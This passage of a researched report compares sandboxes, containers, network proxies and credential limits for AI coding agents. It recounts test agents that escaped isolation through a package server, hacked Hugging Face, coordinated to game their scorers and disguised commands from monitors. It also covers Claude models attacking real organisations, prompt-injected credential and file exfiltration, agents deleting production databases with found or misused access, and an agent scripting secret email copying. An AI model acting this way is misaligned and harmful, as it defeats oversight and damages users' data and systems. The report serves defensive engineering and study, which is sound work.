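Some common development tools fail in Claude Code's sandbox. Docker doesn't work, and most database programs can't connect even to a permitted host, because they don't use the sandbox's proxy. On macOS, git can't connect over SSH, a common encrypted login method, because the connection can't authenticate to the proxy. Developers can exclude particular commands from the sandbox, but those commands then run with the user's full access.

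Claude Code matches a command's text to decide whether to exclude it from the sandbox. A missed match is relatively safe, because the command stays in the sandbox and at worst fails. The risk comes from files that the excluded program reads. Docker can take its instructions from a file in the workspace, so an agent can edit that file inside the sandbox and then have Docker act on it outside. Anthropic recommends narrow exclusions. For a tool that needs only one more folder or host, it suggests giving the sandbox access to that folder or host instead.

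### Sandboxes that fail to start

By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if the platform doesn't support sandboxing or a required component is missing. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, an earlier version of the documentation from 2026, says the program shows a warning when this happens. Zed may also run a command unsandboxed on Linux if bubblewrap doesn't work, and puts a warning in the tool's output. During an overnight run, such a warning could go unread until the work is finished.

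Sandboxes fairly often lack the operating-system support they need. Ubuntu 24.04 and later versions block the kind of namespace that bubblewrap needs unless an administrator adds an exception. Containers may also lack kernel features, and NVIDIA warns that some agent sandboxes inside containers silently fall back to running commands without the sandbox.

Claude Code has a setting that makes it exit at startup if the sandbox isn't available. Developers can also test the sandbox by asking the agent to create a harmless file somewhere it shouldn't be able to write. The agent has to run this test because commands the user types into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox.

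### Separating approval from confinement

An agent can also leave a working sandbox by asking to rerun a failed command outside it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user sees a prompt labelled as unsandboxed. In auto mode, the reviewing model decides, and in bypass mode the command runs without review.

A rule that allows a command also approves retrying it outside the sandbox. Suppose a developer clicked "Don't ask again" for a download tool months ago, thinking it would only turn off a prompt. If the sandbox now blocks the tool from saving a file outside the project, the agent can rerun it with full access without prompting the developer. According to Cursor's documentation, commands on its allowlist skip the sandbox and run immediately. *ParseGap* also found that an approval rule removed a command's confinement in one of the products it tested.

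Approving a command should not change its isolation. A developer can reasonably allow the test command to run every time without wanting it to reach the home folder. Wider access should require a separate request that names the folder or host.

Some products already work this way in part. Gemini CLI can request specific permissions, such as access to a folder or to the network, and a user's approval applies only to that run. Zed lets users approve one host or one folder while the rest of the sandbox stays in place. A user can still approve too much, but the consequences are limited to the access requested.

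Users still need a way to run some commands outside the sandbox, because a tool like Docker may not work under any practical set of limits. In that case, the user can approve unsandboxed execution separately. Claude Code can require a prompt for every unsandboxed retry, even if a rule allows the command. Users can also turn these retries off, although commands they have excluded from the sandbox still run outside it. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings file could turn retries back on after the user had disabled them in their personal settings.

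## Containers, virtual machines and hosted environments

The sandboxes built into coding agents start with access to the developer's whole computer and remove some of it, so most still let commands read nearly everything. Containers, virtual machines and hosted machines start almost empty, and someone adds the project, the tools and any credentials the agent needs.

### What each boundary adds

A *container* gives a group of processes its own file system, usually a small Linux installation, and its own process list and network connections. The processes can use a folder on the host computer only if someone *mounts* it, which makes the real folder appear in the container. But they still send their system calls to the host's kernel, which also runs everything else on the machine. A flaw in that kernel can let a hostile program escape the container.

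Google's gVisor is a program that sits between a container and the host's kernel. It imitates a Linux kernel, handling most of the container's system calls itself and making a much narrower set of requests to the real kernel. An attacker usually has to compromise gVisor before attacking the host. But some programs run more slowly under gVisor, and a few that need unusual kernel features don't run at all.

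A *virtual machine* has its own kernel, which runs on simulated hardware provided by a hypervisor. An agent that takes over this kernel controls only the virtual machine. To reach the host, it needs a flaw in the hypervisor or a carelessly configured connection between the virtual machine and the host. Booting a second operating system takes more time and memory than starting a container.

In a hosted environment, the container or virtual machine runs on someone else's computer, so the developer's other files are not on the machine. The cloud version of Codex runs in containers that OpenAI manages. A setup phase can use the network to install the packages a project needs. Codex then removes the secrets configured for the environment and starts the agent, by default without internet access. Hostile instructions in the project can't make the agent send out the removed secrets, although a password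 saved in the project's files would remain. Hosting also doesn't prevent harm from planted files, because the agent's code eventually returns to the developer, who runs it.

The contents of a container or virtual machine often matter more than the type of boundary around them. Suppose the faulty cleanup script from the sandbox example runs in a container that mounts only the workspace. It can't reach the family photos or the second project, but it can still delete the uncommitted edits, because the mounted folder is the real one. If the container holds a copy of the workspace instead, the developer loses only the copy.

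### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of three products, and it chose each one partly based on how well the typical user can judge what the agent is about to do.

| Product | Where code runs | User's files within reach | What remains afterwards | Start-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | None on the user's computer | Nothing in the container | Starting a container |
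| Claude Code, sandbox on | The developer's own system | Most for reading, the workspace for writing | Changes to the workspace | Very little |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | The folder the user selects and a settings folder | Changes to those folders | Booting a virtual machine |

The chat service claude.ai can write and run code, but it discards the file system after each session. According to Anthropic, this leaves very little for an agent to damage but limits what the agent can do, since it has no lasting workspace. Most of the security work before launch went into protecting Anthropic's own servers and isolating customers from one another.

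Claude Code runs alongside the developer's files and tools because it needs access to them. In the phishing exercise of February 2026, Anthropic ran the malicious prompt 25 times, and Claude read the cloud credentials and sent them out in 24 of those runs. In a container without those credentials, Claude would have had none to send.

Claude Cowork's virtual machine can see the folder the user selects, but the user's credentials stay in the host's password store. The user can make the folder read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last option would have stopped the cleanup script from deleting files, though an agent that can write to a file can presumably still overwrite its contents. A link inside a permitted folder can also point to a file elsewhere, so the program that mounts the folder has to follow the link before it checks the path.

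Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine. Two operate outside the guest's kernel and would still hold if an agent gained full control of the guest. Anthropic reports that the established components, including gVisor and the hypervisors, have been dependable across its products, but its own proxy failed and let data out through a permitted service. Willison complains that vendors rarely document their sandboxes well enough for users to know how far to trust them, but he praises Anthropic's account as an exception.

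### Why the agent program left the virtual machine

In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, including the loop that sends text to the model and carries out its tool calls. Unlike Claude Code, that version had no program outside the virtual machine that could let a command run without isolation.

Anthropic originally ran both Cowork's agent loop and its code execution inside a virtual machine. If the virtual machine didn't start, Cowork didn't work at all, and the agent couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the loop to the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine. The agent can now respond when the virtual machine crashes, and the virtual machine still limits the files and network connections available to any code the agent runs.

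Anthropic says the change had minimal security impact. That seems reasonable for damage done by code, such as the cleanup script, which still can't reach the user's other folders. But the program that handles the model's requests now runs outside the virtual machine, so the protection depends on that program sending all code there. A flaw in the program could also do more harm than before.

Anthropic moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine as well. They were harder to audit inside it and could break when it was updated. Some couldn't work there because they had to communicate with a database or another program on the host. Anthropic now treats local MCP servers like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to allow. If a user adds a server with access to a database, the agent can reach that database through the server.

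### Setup work and lost visibility

OpenAI's example container for Codex shows how much a developer has to configure. It includes the usual development tools, a firewall that allows connections only to listed destinations, and folders that keep command history and Codex's configuration between runs. OpenAI calls the firewall a starting point that teams may need to strengthen.

If the container blocks the kernel features that Codex's own sandbox needs, OpenAI advises developers to turn that sandbox off and rely on the container for isolation. It warns that in this setup a malicious project can send out anything in the container, including Codex's credentials, and recommends the setup only for trusted repositories. The container still protects the rest of the laptop, but the developer has to decide what is safe to put inside it.

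Keeping folders between runs saves time, but Anthropic warns that hostile instructions in an agent's saved memory or a mounted workspace load again each time the agent starts. Deleting the container after each task does not remove instructions stored outside it.

Many companies run *endpoint detection* software, which monitors employees' computers for signs of an attack. Cowork's virtual machine shows up in this software as a single process, and the software can't inspect the programs inside. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. The virtual machine may therefore limit the damage an agent can do but also delay the company in noticing a problem.

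### How agents got out at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

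Each agent had its own container with no direct internet connection. Because agents often need to install software, the containers could reach a shared internal package server. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in this server to reach the internet. There they found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Using these tokens and further flaws in Hugging Face's systems, they ran code on 41 of the workers behind its dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended.

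The shared server also let the agents cooperate. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the server as a message board, though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

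METR took no payment for the investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential details. Because the transcripts were so long, METR relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and it describes those agents as often unreliable. It also didn't check OpenAI's separate report. The technical explanation of how the isolation failed therefore comes from OpenAI, which says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings.

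The sandboxes had other weak points besides the package server. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted their test sandbox. OpenAI's network controls blocked one of them from the internet until it found a way through the package server. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take over the machine it ran on, then spread to other parts of OpenAI's research systems. The 19 July events played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

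These failures need different remedies. A separate kernel for each container would have made the kernel flaw much less useful, but it would not have closed the route through the package server, because code in a virtual machine connected to the same server could have got out the same way. OpenAI has since required virtual machines for high-risk code, removed the package server from that environment, and added network controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster.

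OpenAI also missed chances to stop the agents earlier. Some agents had reached the internet through the package server in May. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to one of the evaluations and decided to let it continue. On 5 July, staff shut the server down after finding that agents had taken control of it. The tests resumed on 7 July on a rebuilt server, and within a day agents were online again.

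### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a simpler failure. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organizations across six of them. The models had been instructed to attack a fictional target and told they had no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments, had misunderstood each other and left the connection open, so no model had to break an isolation mechanism.

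The consequences were still serious. Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In all four of its runs, it recognized that the system was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the public registry removed it. An internal research model compromised one company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The earliest incident happened in April, and neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

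Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs had an open connection, so this rate doesn't show how likely an agent with one is to do harm.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a mismatch between the models' behaviour and what people intend). It has since revised that diagnosis. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brings the total to seven runs.

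### Findings since September

OpenAI's improvements after July did not prevent another escape. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an agent reached the internet from a training sandbox in September and ran for two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training again, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

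Besides Anthropic's three incidents, Meta, Google and OpenAI have disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. He said that staff had not set up the isolation controls as intended and that the company fixed the problem the same day. His explanation fits Anthropic's account of an open connection, but he has published few technical details that would let others check it.

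California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This alleged total can't be used as a count of broken sandboxes, because an agent can misbehave without leaving its sandbox. On 18 November, for example, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. The agent never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

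### How these tests differ from a developer's work

In the July tests, OpenAI told agents to attack software and gave some of them far more time to reason than its products allow. To measure the models' full capabilities, it also turned off safeguards that its products include. An unreleased research model, trained to be highly persistent, did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, but with reduced safeguards.

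OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and agent program it uses in Codex. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell to less than 1 percent of its previous level. Auto-review would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record OpenAI tested. These results suggest that ordinary users face a much lower risk, but the results come from OpenAI itself and concern a failure it already knew about.

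A reviewing model also needs an accurate record of what the agent did. METR found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, agents disguised some commands as different ones, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors use. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records.

Some of the behaviour began with ordinary work. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach, and the agent tried to break into the package server to get online. A developer's agent can meet the same obstacle when a download fails or a link is dead. It is unlikely to have hundreds of other agents to help it, but it may have access to a company package server or build system that other projects also use.

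An open internet connection is easier to overlook than a broken sandbox. Anthropic and Irregular both specialize in this kind of testing, but neither noticed the open connection in their tests for about three months. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests began could have revealed it. A developer can do a basic version of that check by trying to reach an outside website from inside the container before starting the agent.

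## Network rules and credentials

Few coding agents can work offline, because they download packages, exchange code with a code host and send every step to the model's servers. Egress rules therefore have to leave some connections open, and the agent's credentials determine what it can do through them.

### How a proxy checks a connection

A sandboxed command in Claude Code has no direct route to the internet. Anthropic says that on Linux the command runs in a network namespace with no outside connection, and that on macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to a proxy. The proxy runs on the developer's computer, outside the sandbox.

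Suppose a project's tests need a package from a public registry. The package tool sends a connection request to the proxy, which checks the registry's hostname against its lists of allowed and denied domains. The allowlist starts empty, so in Manual mode the first request for each new host produces a prompt. In auto mode, the agent lists the hosts a command needs, and the reviewing model evaluates them together with the command. If the model approves, those hosts are open only while that command runs.

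If a user approves a host with "Don't ask again", it stays open in later sessions. A rule that lets the built-in web tool read a site also opens that site to sandboxed commands, which can upload as well as download. In bypass mode, the proxy also lets commands reach unlisted hosts. Claude Code has a strict setting that makes the proxy refuse unlisted hosts in every mode, without prompting the user.

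Codex has separate settings for network access and the proxy, and both are off by default. OpenAI notes that turning on network access alone gives commands unrestricted outbound access. A developer who does this to install one package therefore lets commands connect to any destination.

Checking the hostname isn't enough, because whoever owns a name chooses the address it points to. An attacker could point a name to a service on the developer's machine, or to the local address where a cloud server gets its credentials. Claude Code's proxy therefore looks up the address of an allowed name and refuses to connect if that address is local. Codex makes a similar check, but OpenAI warns that an attacker may still be able to change the address after the check.

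By default, Claude Code's proxy reads the hostname that a program gives it but does not decrypt the request that follows. Anthropic warns that a program could therefore name an allowed host and still reach a different one. Developers can supply a stricter proxy that decrypts each request, inspects it and encrypts it again, but they have to install its certificate inside the sandbox so that programs trust it.

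### What an allowed domain permits

A rule that allows a domain opens every function reachable there, which is why Anthropic now describes each allowlist entry as a "capability grant". For example, the code host that supplies a project's libraries also accepts uploads from anyone with an account. Docker, which makes container software and a sandbox for agents, warns that allowing such a broad domain could let agents send data out.

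Anthropic learned from an outside report that an attacker could steal files from Claude Cowork through a connection its proxy allowed. Cowork needs Anthropic's service to run, so the proxy allowed connections there. The attack started with a malicious file in the user's workspace, which contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace, and used the attacker's key to upload them to Anthropic's file storage. The proxy let the upload through because it was going to Anthropic's address, so the files reached the attacker's account even though the sandbox had worked as designed.

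As a fix, a proxy inside each Cowork virtual machine now intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests that carry that machine's own session token. It therefore rejects requests that use a key that arrived in a file. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because requests can be traced to their session only from there.

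This fix covers only one service, which Anthropic runs. A company that allows a code host or a storage service would need a similar check for each, perhaps one that accepts uploads only to the company's own account. If the agent can work without the service, it is simpler not to allow it. OpenAI (2026) published an example of its own network policy for Codex. The policy allows OpenAI's domains and Microsoft's login page, blocks a public text-sharing site, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. OpenAI also logs the proxy's decisions, which helps its security team investigate alerts.

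Anthropic's claim that its model-based defences had nothing unusual to catch in the Cowork case may be too strong. The user had not asked for an upload, and a reviewing model that compares actions with the user's request could in principle have noticed the mismatch. But the upload went to a service that Cowork uses constantly, so it would have looked more ordinary than an upload to a stranger's website.

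### When the user passes on the attack

A reviewer has even less evidence to judge by when the harmful request comes from the user. In Anthropic's February 2026 phishing exercise, an employee ran a prompt received by email. In 24 of 25 runs, Claude read the Amazon Web Services (AWS) credentials file, encoded its contents and sent them to an outside address.

The 25 runs show that the one success with the employee wasn't a fluke, but because they all repeated a single prompt, they don't show how often such tricks work in general. Anthropic points out that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

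The action matched the request, so to spot the problem, a reviewer would have needed to know that the employee hadn't written the prompt and didn't understand it. Neither fact appears in the transcript. Auto mode's hard rule against data leaks might have blocked the request, but Anthropic's account of the exercise doesn't include a run with that rule turned on.

Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have worked, either a file rule that hides the credentials or a proxy that blocks connections to the outside address.

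Claude Code's default settings provide neither limit, and turning on the sandbox would still leave the credentials file readable. In Manual mode, Claude Code would then ask the employee who had just agreed to run the instructions whether to allow the request to the outside address. With the strict allowlist, the employee would not be asked to make that decision.

After the exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the team added a marker to the thread to help it notice if an agent picked up the text.

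### Limiting what a credential can do

An agent that needs access to a service rarely needs to hold the key. In its guide to secure deployment, Anthropic recommends a proxy outside the agent's environment that authenticates each outgoing request by adding the key, so the key never enters the agent's files or conversation.

Claude Code's sandbox offers a version of this called masking. A sandboxed command sees a placeholder instead of the credential, and the proxy substitutes the real value on requests to hosts the developer has chosen. With masking, a sandboxed command in the phishing exercise would have encoded a useless placeholder on Linux and failed to read the file on macOS. Masking depends on an experimental feature that decrypts traffic at the proxy. If the developer names no hosts for a credential, the proxy supplies the real value to every allowed host.

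The web version of Claude Code uses a proxy built for git. Inside the sandbox, git has only a limited credential that works with this proxy. When the agent tries to push code, the proxy verifies the credential and checks, among other things, that the push goes to the branch configured for the session. It then attaches the user's real GitHub token and forwards the request to GitHub. According to Anthropic, even compromised code in the sandbox never holds that token. The proxy allows much less than a rule that permits any connection to GitHub, because it also checks what the agent sends.

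The cloud version of Codex removes configured secrets before the agent starts. This works for secrets needed only during setup, such as a password for a private package registry, but not for a test that has to log in to a live service, because the test runs after the secret is removed.

If the agent needs access while it works, the service can limit its credential's rights and lifetime. Anthropic says an agent with a read-only database login can be deployed far more widely than one that writes to production. Cowork's session token has fewer rights than the user's credentials, and Anthropic can revoke it separately.

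| Measure | What it prevents | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy that adds the key | Copying the key for use elsewhere | Anything the key permits, through the proxy |
| Git proxy | Pushing to another branch | Push harmful code to the permitted branch |
| Secrets removed before the start | Reading those secrets | Use any password left in the project's files |
| Read-only database login | Changing or deleting records | Read records and perhaps disclose them |
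| Short-lived token | Use of a leaked token after it expires | Damage while the token is valid |

Hiding a key protects it from theft, but a proxy that adds an administrator's key to a deletion request still authorizes the deletion. The key's permissions also have to be narrow.

### How Claude Code deleted a course platform

In February 2026, an agent with valid cloud access deleted a live database. The engineer Alexey Grigorev gives a detailed account in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop.

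Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to AWS. He managed his cloud systems with Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud resources according to a written description and lists the resources it manages in a *state file*. The new site shared a Terraform setup with DataTalks.Club, a course platform that held two and a half years of students' work. Claude had advised keeping the two separate, but Grigorev wanted to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

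At about 10 p.m. on 26 February, Grigorev had the agent run Terraform from a new computer. The state file was still on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems and started building everything again. Grigorev noticed a surprisingly long list of new resources and stopped the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He asked the agent to find and delete only those.

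While the agent was deleting them through AWS's command-line tool, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. Without Grigorev noticing, the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. The agent then said that removing the resources through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it continue. At about 11 p.m., Terraform deleted the database, network, servers and load balancers. The automatic database backups disappeared too.

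The agent was mistaken about which resources the state file covered. Nobody had attacked it, and it had permission to use every tool and credential involved. Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent and on backups he had not tested.

### Which safeguards would have prevented the loss

| Safeguard | Would it have prevented the loss? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Probably not | Grigorev knew the agent was going to run the destroy command and agreed |
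| Rule against Terraform's destroy command | Only by that route | The agent could also delete resources with AWS's tool |
| Reviewing model | Uncertain | The user had asked for deletions, and the command didn't list its targets |
| Local sandbox | No | AWS carried out the deletion on its own servers |
| Container or virtual machine | No | The agent would have needed the same AWS access inside it |
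| Egress rules by hostname | No | Terraform needs AWS to create resources as well as delete them |
| Short-lived credential | No | The deletion happened during the task the credential was for |
| Credential limited to the new site | Yes | AWS would have refused to delete the course platform |
| Deletion protection | Probably | AWS would have refused until someone switched the protection off |
| Independent backups | No | They would have made recovery faster and more certain |

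A local sandbox can protect the files on Grigorev's laptop, but the database was on AWS. If the sandbox blocks Terraform's connection to AWS, he can't do the work, and if it allows the connection, AWS accepts the deletion because it comes from an authorized user. Claude Code's documentation warns that Terraform may fail inside the macOS sandbox and suggests running it outside, where it has the developer's full access and stored credentials.

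A prompt that showed the effects of the command could have worked. Terraform can list the resources it will delete, and the production database would have been on that list. An unexpected list of new resources had alerted Grigorev earlier that evening. He now has the agent prepare the plan, then reads it and runs the commands himself.

Auto mode's reviewer would have received the user's request to delete only duplicates, and its rules against irreversible destruction might have been enough to trigger a block. Its input would also have included the agent's step of unpacking the archive. But it doesn't read tool results, so it probably couldn't have detected that the new state file listed the live platform.

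The most reliable protection would have been a separate AWS account for the new site, with credentials that couldn't reach the course platform. The same mistake would then have destroyed only the unfinished site. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev discusses why access boundaries matter more than trying to block every dangerous command. Limiting a credential's permissions is harder when the agent has to delete some resources and keep others in the same account, because somebody must first mark which ones it may delete.

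A sandbox can help when an agent finds production access that nobody gave it. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, which hosted the database, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found a long-lived Railway token on the user's computer. The token gave access to the whole account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project. A sandbox that hid the token or blocked connections to Railway would have stopped the deletion.

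### Backups and recovery

Both companies recovered their data, but neither could have counted on it. Grigorev found a record of the previous night's backup in AWS's console but couldn't open it. He upgraded his support plan, which added about 10 percent to his cloud costs, and AWS found a copy that he couldn't see. AWS restored the database 24 hours after the deletion, with 1,943,200 rows in the table of course answers alone.

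PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, at first thought the loss was much worse than it was. Information Age reports that PocketOS's latest backups were in the same volume as its database, and that the newest copy Crane said he could recover was three months old. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway later recovered the database. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and Railway keeps separate copies elsewhere in case of disasters.

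Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the agent used the programming interface, where deletions took effect at once. Another customer had asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that such deletions were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface, as Tom's Hardware also reported. The delay applies to every deletion, so it doesn't depend on recognizing a dangerous request.

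Grigorev also turned on deletion protection in Terraform and AWS. He notes that someone can still remove these protections from the command line. An agent with the same rights could therefore switch them off.

His new backups are independent of Terraform, so deleting everything it manages no longer deletes them. Each night, an automated process tests recovery by building a new database from the latest backup and running a simple query on it. The process then stops the new database but keeps it ready for use.

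Even with nightly backups, students could lose up to 21 hours of work if the backup ran at 2 a.m. and the deletion happened at 11 p.m. The backups also need protection from the agent's credentials. Grigorev's storage keeps earlier versions of deleted files, but an agent with full rights to the account could presumably delete those too. Keeping a copy in a separate account, with credentials the agent never receives, would prevent that.

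## The safeguards compared on the same tests

Most published figures on these safeguards come from separate tests, with different agents, tasks and dangers. Anthropic's 17 percent miss rate for overeager actions can't be compared with the number of commands that get past a filter to determine which safeguard prevents more damage. That comparison requires running the same attacks against several safeguards. *Names Are Not Objects*, a preprint from October 2026, does this for a command allowlist, an allowlist combined with a sandbox, and a new design called Zero-Trust Agent Cells.

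### 74 attacks on one small project

The new design addresses the problem that a check usually inspects a name, such as a file path or the text of a command, while the damage depends on what the name refers to. For example, a file with a harmless name can link to the project's password file, and a rule that protects the password file by name won't stop an agent from reading it through the link.

The allowlist in the test accepts only paths inside the project, listed git operations and listed hosts, and it never asks a person. The second configuration adds a command sandbox modelled on those in current products. Programs in it can read anything on the computer, but can write only in the workspace and a temporary folder, and have no network access. The agent's own process, including its file tools, runs outside the sandbox.

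In Zero-Trust Agent Cells, the agent runs in a much tighter sandbox and can't open the project's files, start other programs or use the network. It can only send requests to a *broker*, a separate program that identifies the object each request concerns, applies the policy to that object, and checks again when it carries out the request. Any program the broker starts runs in a second sandbox generated from the same policy. A reviewer must approve sensitive requests, and each approval covers one use of one object.

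The test assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, so scripts sent the attacks and the results don't depend on whether a model would have followed a hostile instruction. The test computer held fake passwords, a fake access key and a fake home folder. After each attack, a program checked whether the attack had reached its goal, for example whether a fake secret had arrived at a server or a file outside the project had changed.

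| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded, of 74 | Attacks held for a reviewer | Operations completed, of 46 | Workflows completed, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 74 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| Allowlist | 66 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| Allowlist and command sandbox | 56 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| Broker, agent not sandboxed | 12 | 13 | 43 | 4 |
| Broker, agent sandboxed | 2 | 14 | 43 | 4 |

Eleven of the attacks forge or reuse signed requests and approvals. The allowlist configurations don't use signed requests or approvals, so they automatically fail all eleven. On the other 63 attacks, the allowlist fails 55, the allowlist with a sandbox fails 45, and the full broker system still fails 2.

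The suite also imitates ten attacks on coding agents that security researchers disclosed in 2025 and 2026. All ten succeeded against the allowlist. Adding the sandbox stopped the four that required a program to act outside the workspace, but not the six that relied on a file in the workspace or a write through a link. The full broker system blocked seven and held three for review.

### Results by kind of damage

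The preprint assigns each attack one of five goals. Adding up its attack-by-attack results gives these totals:

| Attacker's goal | Attacks | Succeeded against allowlist | Succeeded against allowlist and sandbox | Succeeded against full broker system | Held by full broker system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read protected files | 21 | 17 | 17 | 0 | 5 |
| Send data out | 10 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Change protected files | 11 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
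| Run forbidden code | 19 | 17 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Use another's identity or approval, or act without authority | 13 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 2 |

The command sandbox stopped no additional attempts to read protected files, because it lets programs read everything. It reduced the number of successful attempts involving forbidden code from 17 to 10. Eight of the remaining ten used planted files.

All eight planted-file attacks defeated both the allowlist and the sandbox. In three, the simulated developer's ordinary tools then started the planted code. The other five need an interactive editor or another agent, so the test checked only that the planted file was in place with its harmful content. The broker blocked three of the eight attacks and held five for review. It recognizes these files from a list, so it misses the same files as the protected-file lists in current sandboxes, including ordinary test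 and build files.

Five attacks used the agent's tools to try to change ordinary files elsewhere on the computer, such as the shell's startup file. Four succeeded against the allowlist alone, and two succeeded against the allowlist with a sandbox. Both used the agent's file tool, which followed a link out of the project. The sandbox stopped the attempts made by shell commands but did not cover the file tool.

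The suite provides less evidence about the other two kinds of damage. No attack simply deletes the project's code, and none uses a valid key to erase records on a remote service. Two attacks did reach an internal administration service through an allowed address, and both worked with or without the command sandbox.

### What the broker's result depends on

The broker still needs a sandbox around the agent. When the author removed it, all ten attacks that bypass the broker succeeded. For instance, the agent could read a private login key directly or edit the store of approvals to approve its own request.

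The design also relies heavily on the reviewer. Removing the approval step let 18 more attacks succeed, more than removing any other single defence. Those 18 included 13 of the 14 attacks that the full system had held for review. A reviewer who approved every request without reading it would therefore raise the number of successful attacks from 2 to about 15, which is still far below 56. Real users do approve most requests. In the test, the reviewer never responded to requests that arose from attacks, and a simulated reviewer approved every request that arose in harmless work. The broker does show the real object behind a request, so a reviewer sees an attempt to read the password file even if the agent asked for a link that points to it. It is unknown whether that makes people more careful.

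The two attacks that succeeded disguised an access key and sent it to an allowed server. The broker scans outgoing requests for known key patterns, but it can't recognize every way of encoding a secret. To prevent such leaks, the preprint suggests not giving one agent both sensitive data and a way to send it out.

While building the test, the author found eight flaws in the broker system. Seven were mismatches between a name and the object it referred to. In one, a reviewer approved reading a harmless certificate through a link, and the agent pointed the link at the password file before using the approval. The tested version fixes all eight flaws.

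### What the stronger protection cost

The simpler configurations completed all 46 ordinary operations and all seven workflows without a prompt. The broker completed four of the workflows and 43 of the operations, with eight prompts during the operations. It failed when a program needed to start another program, and when Python needed to create a *virtual environment* (an isolated set of packages) or read the project's protected settings. One workflow failed because the broker refuses a git option that commits all changed files at once.

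The ban on starting further programs would be a serious obstacle in practice, because many build tools constantly start other programs. The ban is meant to stop a program left running in the background from swapping one folder for another between the broker's check and its use of the folder. Speed is less of a problem. A request takes about 4 milliseconds, and starting Python takes 26.4 milliseconds instead of 8.0, which a developer waiting for a language model would hardly notice.

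The author designed both the broker and the attacks, ran all the tests on one Mac with one small Python project, and imitated the sandboxes of commercial agents instead of testing the products. No real coding agent has run in the system, and there is no Linux version. None of the configurations includes a reviewing model, so the preprint can't show whether one would have stopped more attacks than the command sandbox did.

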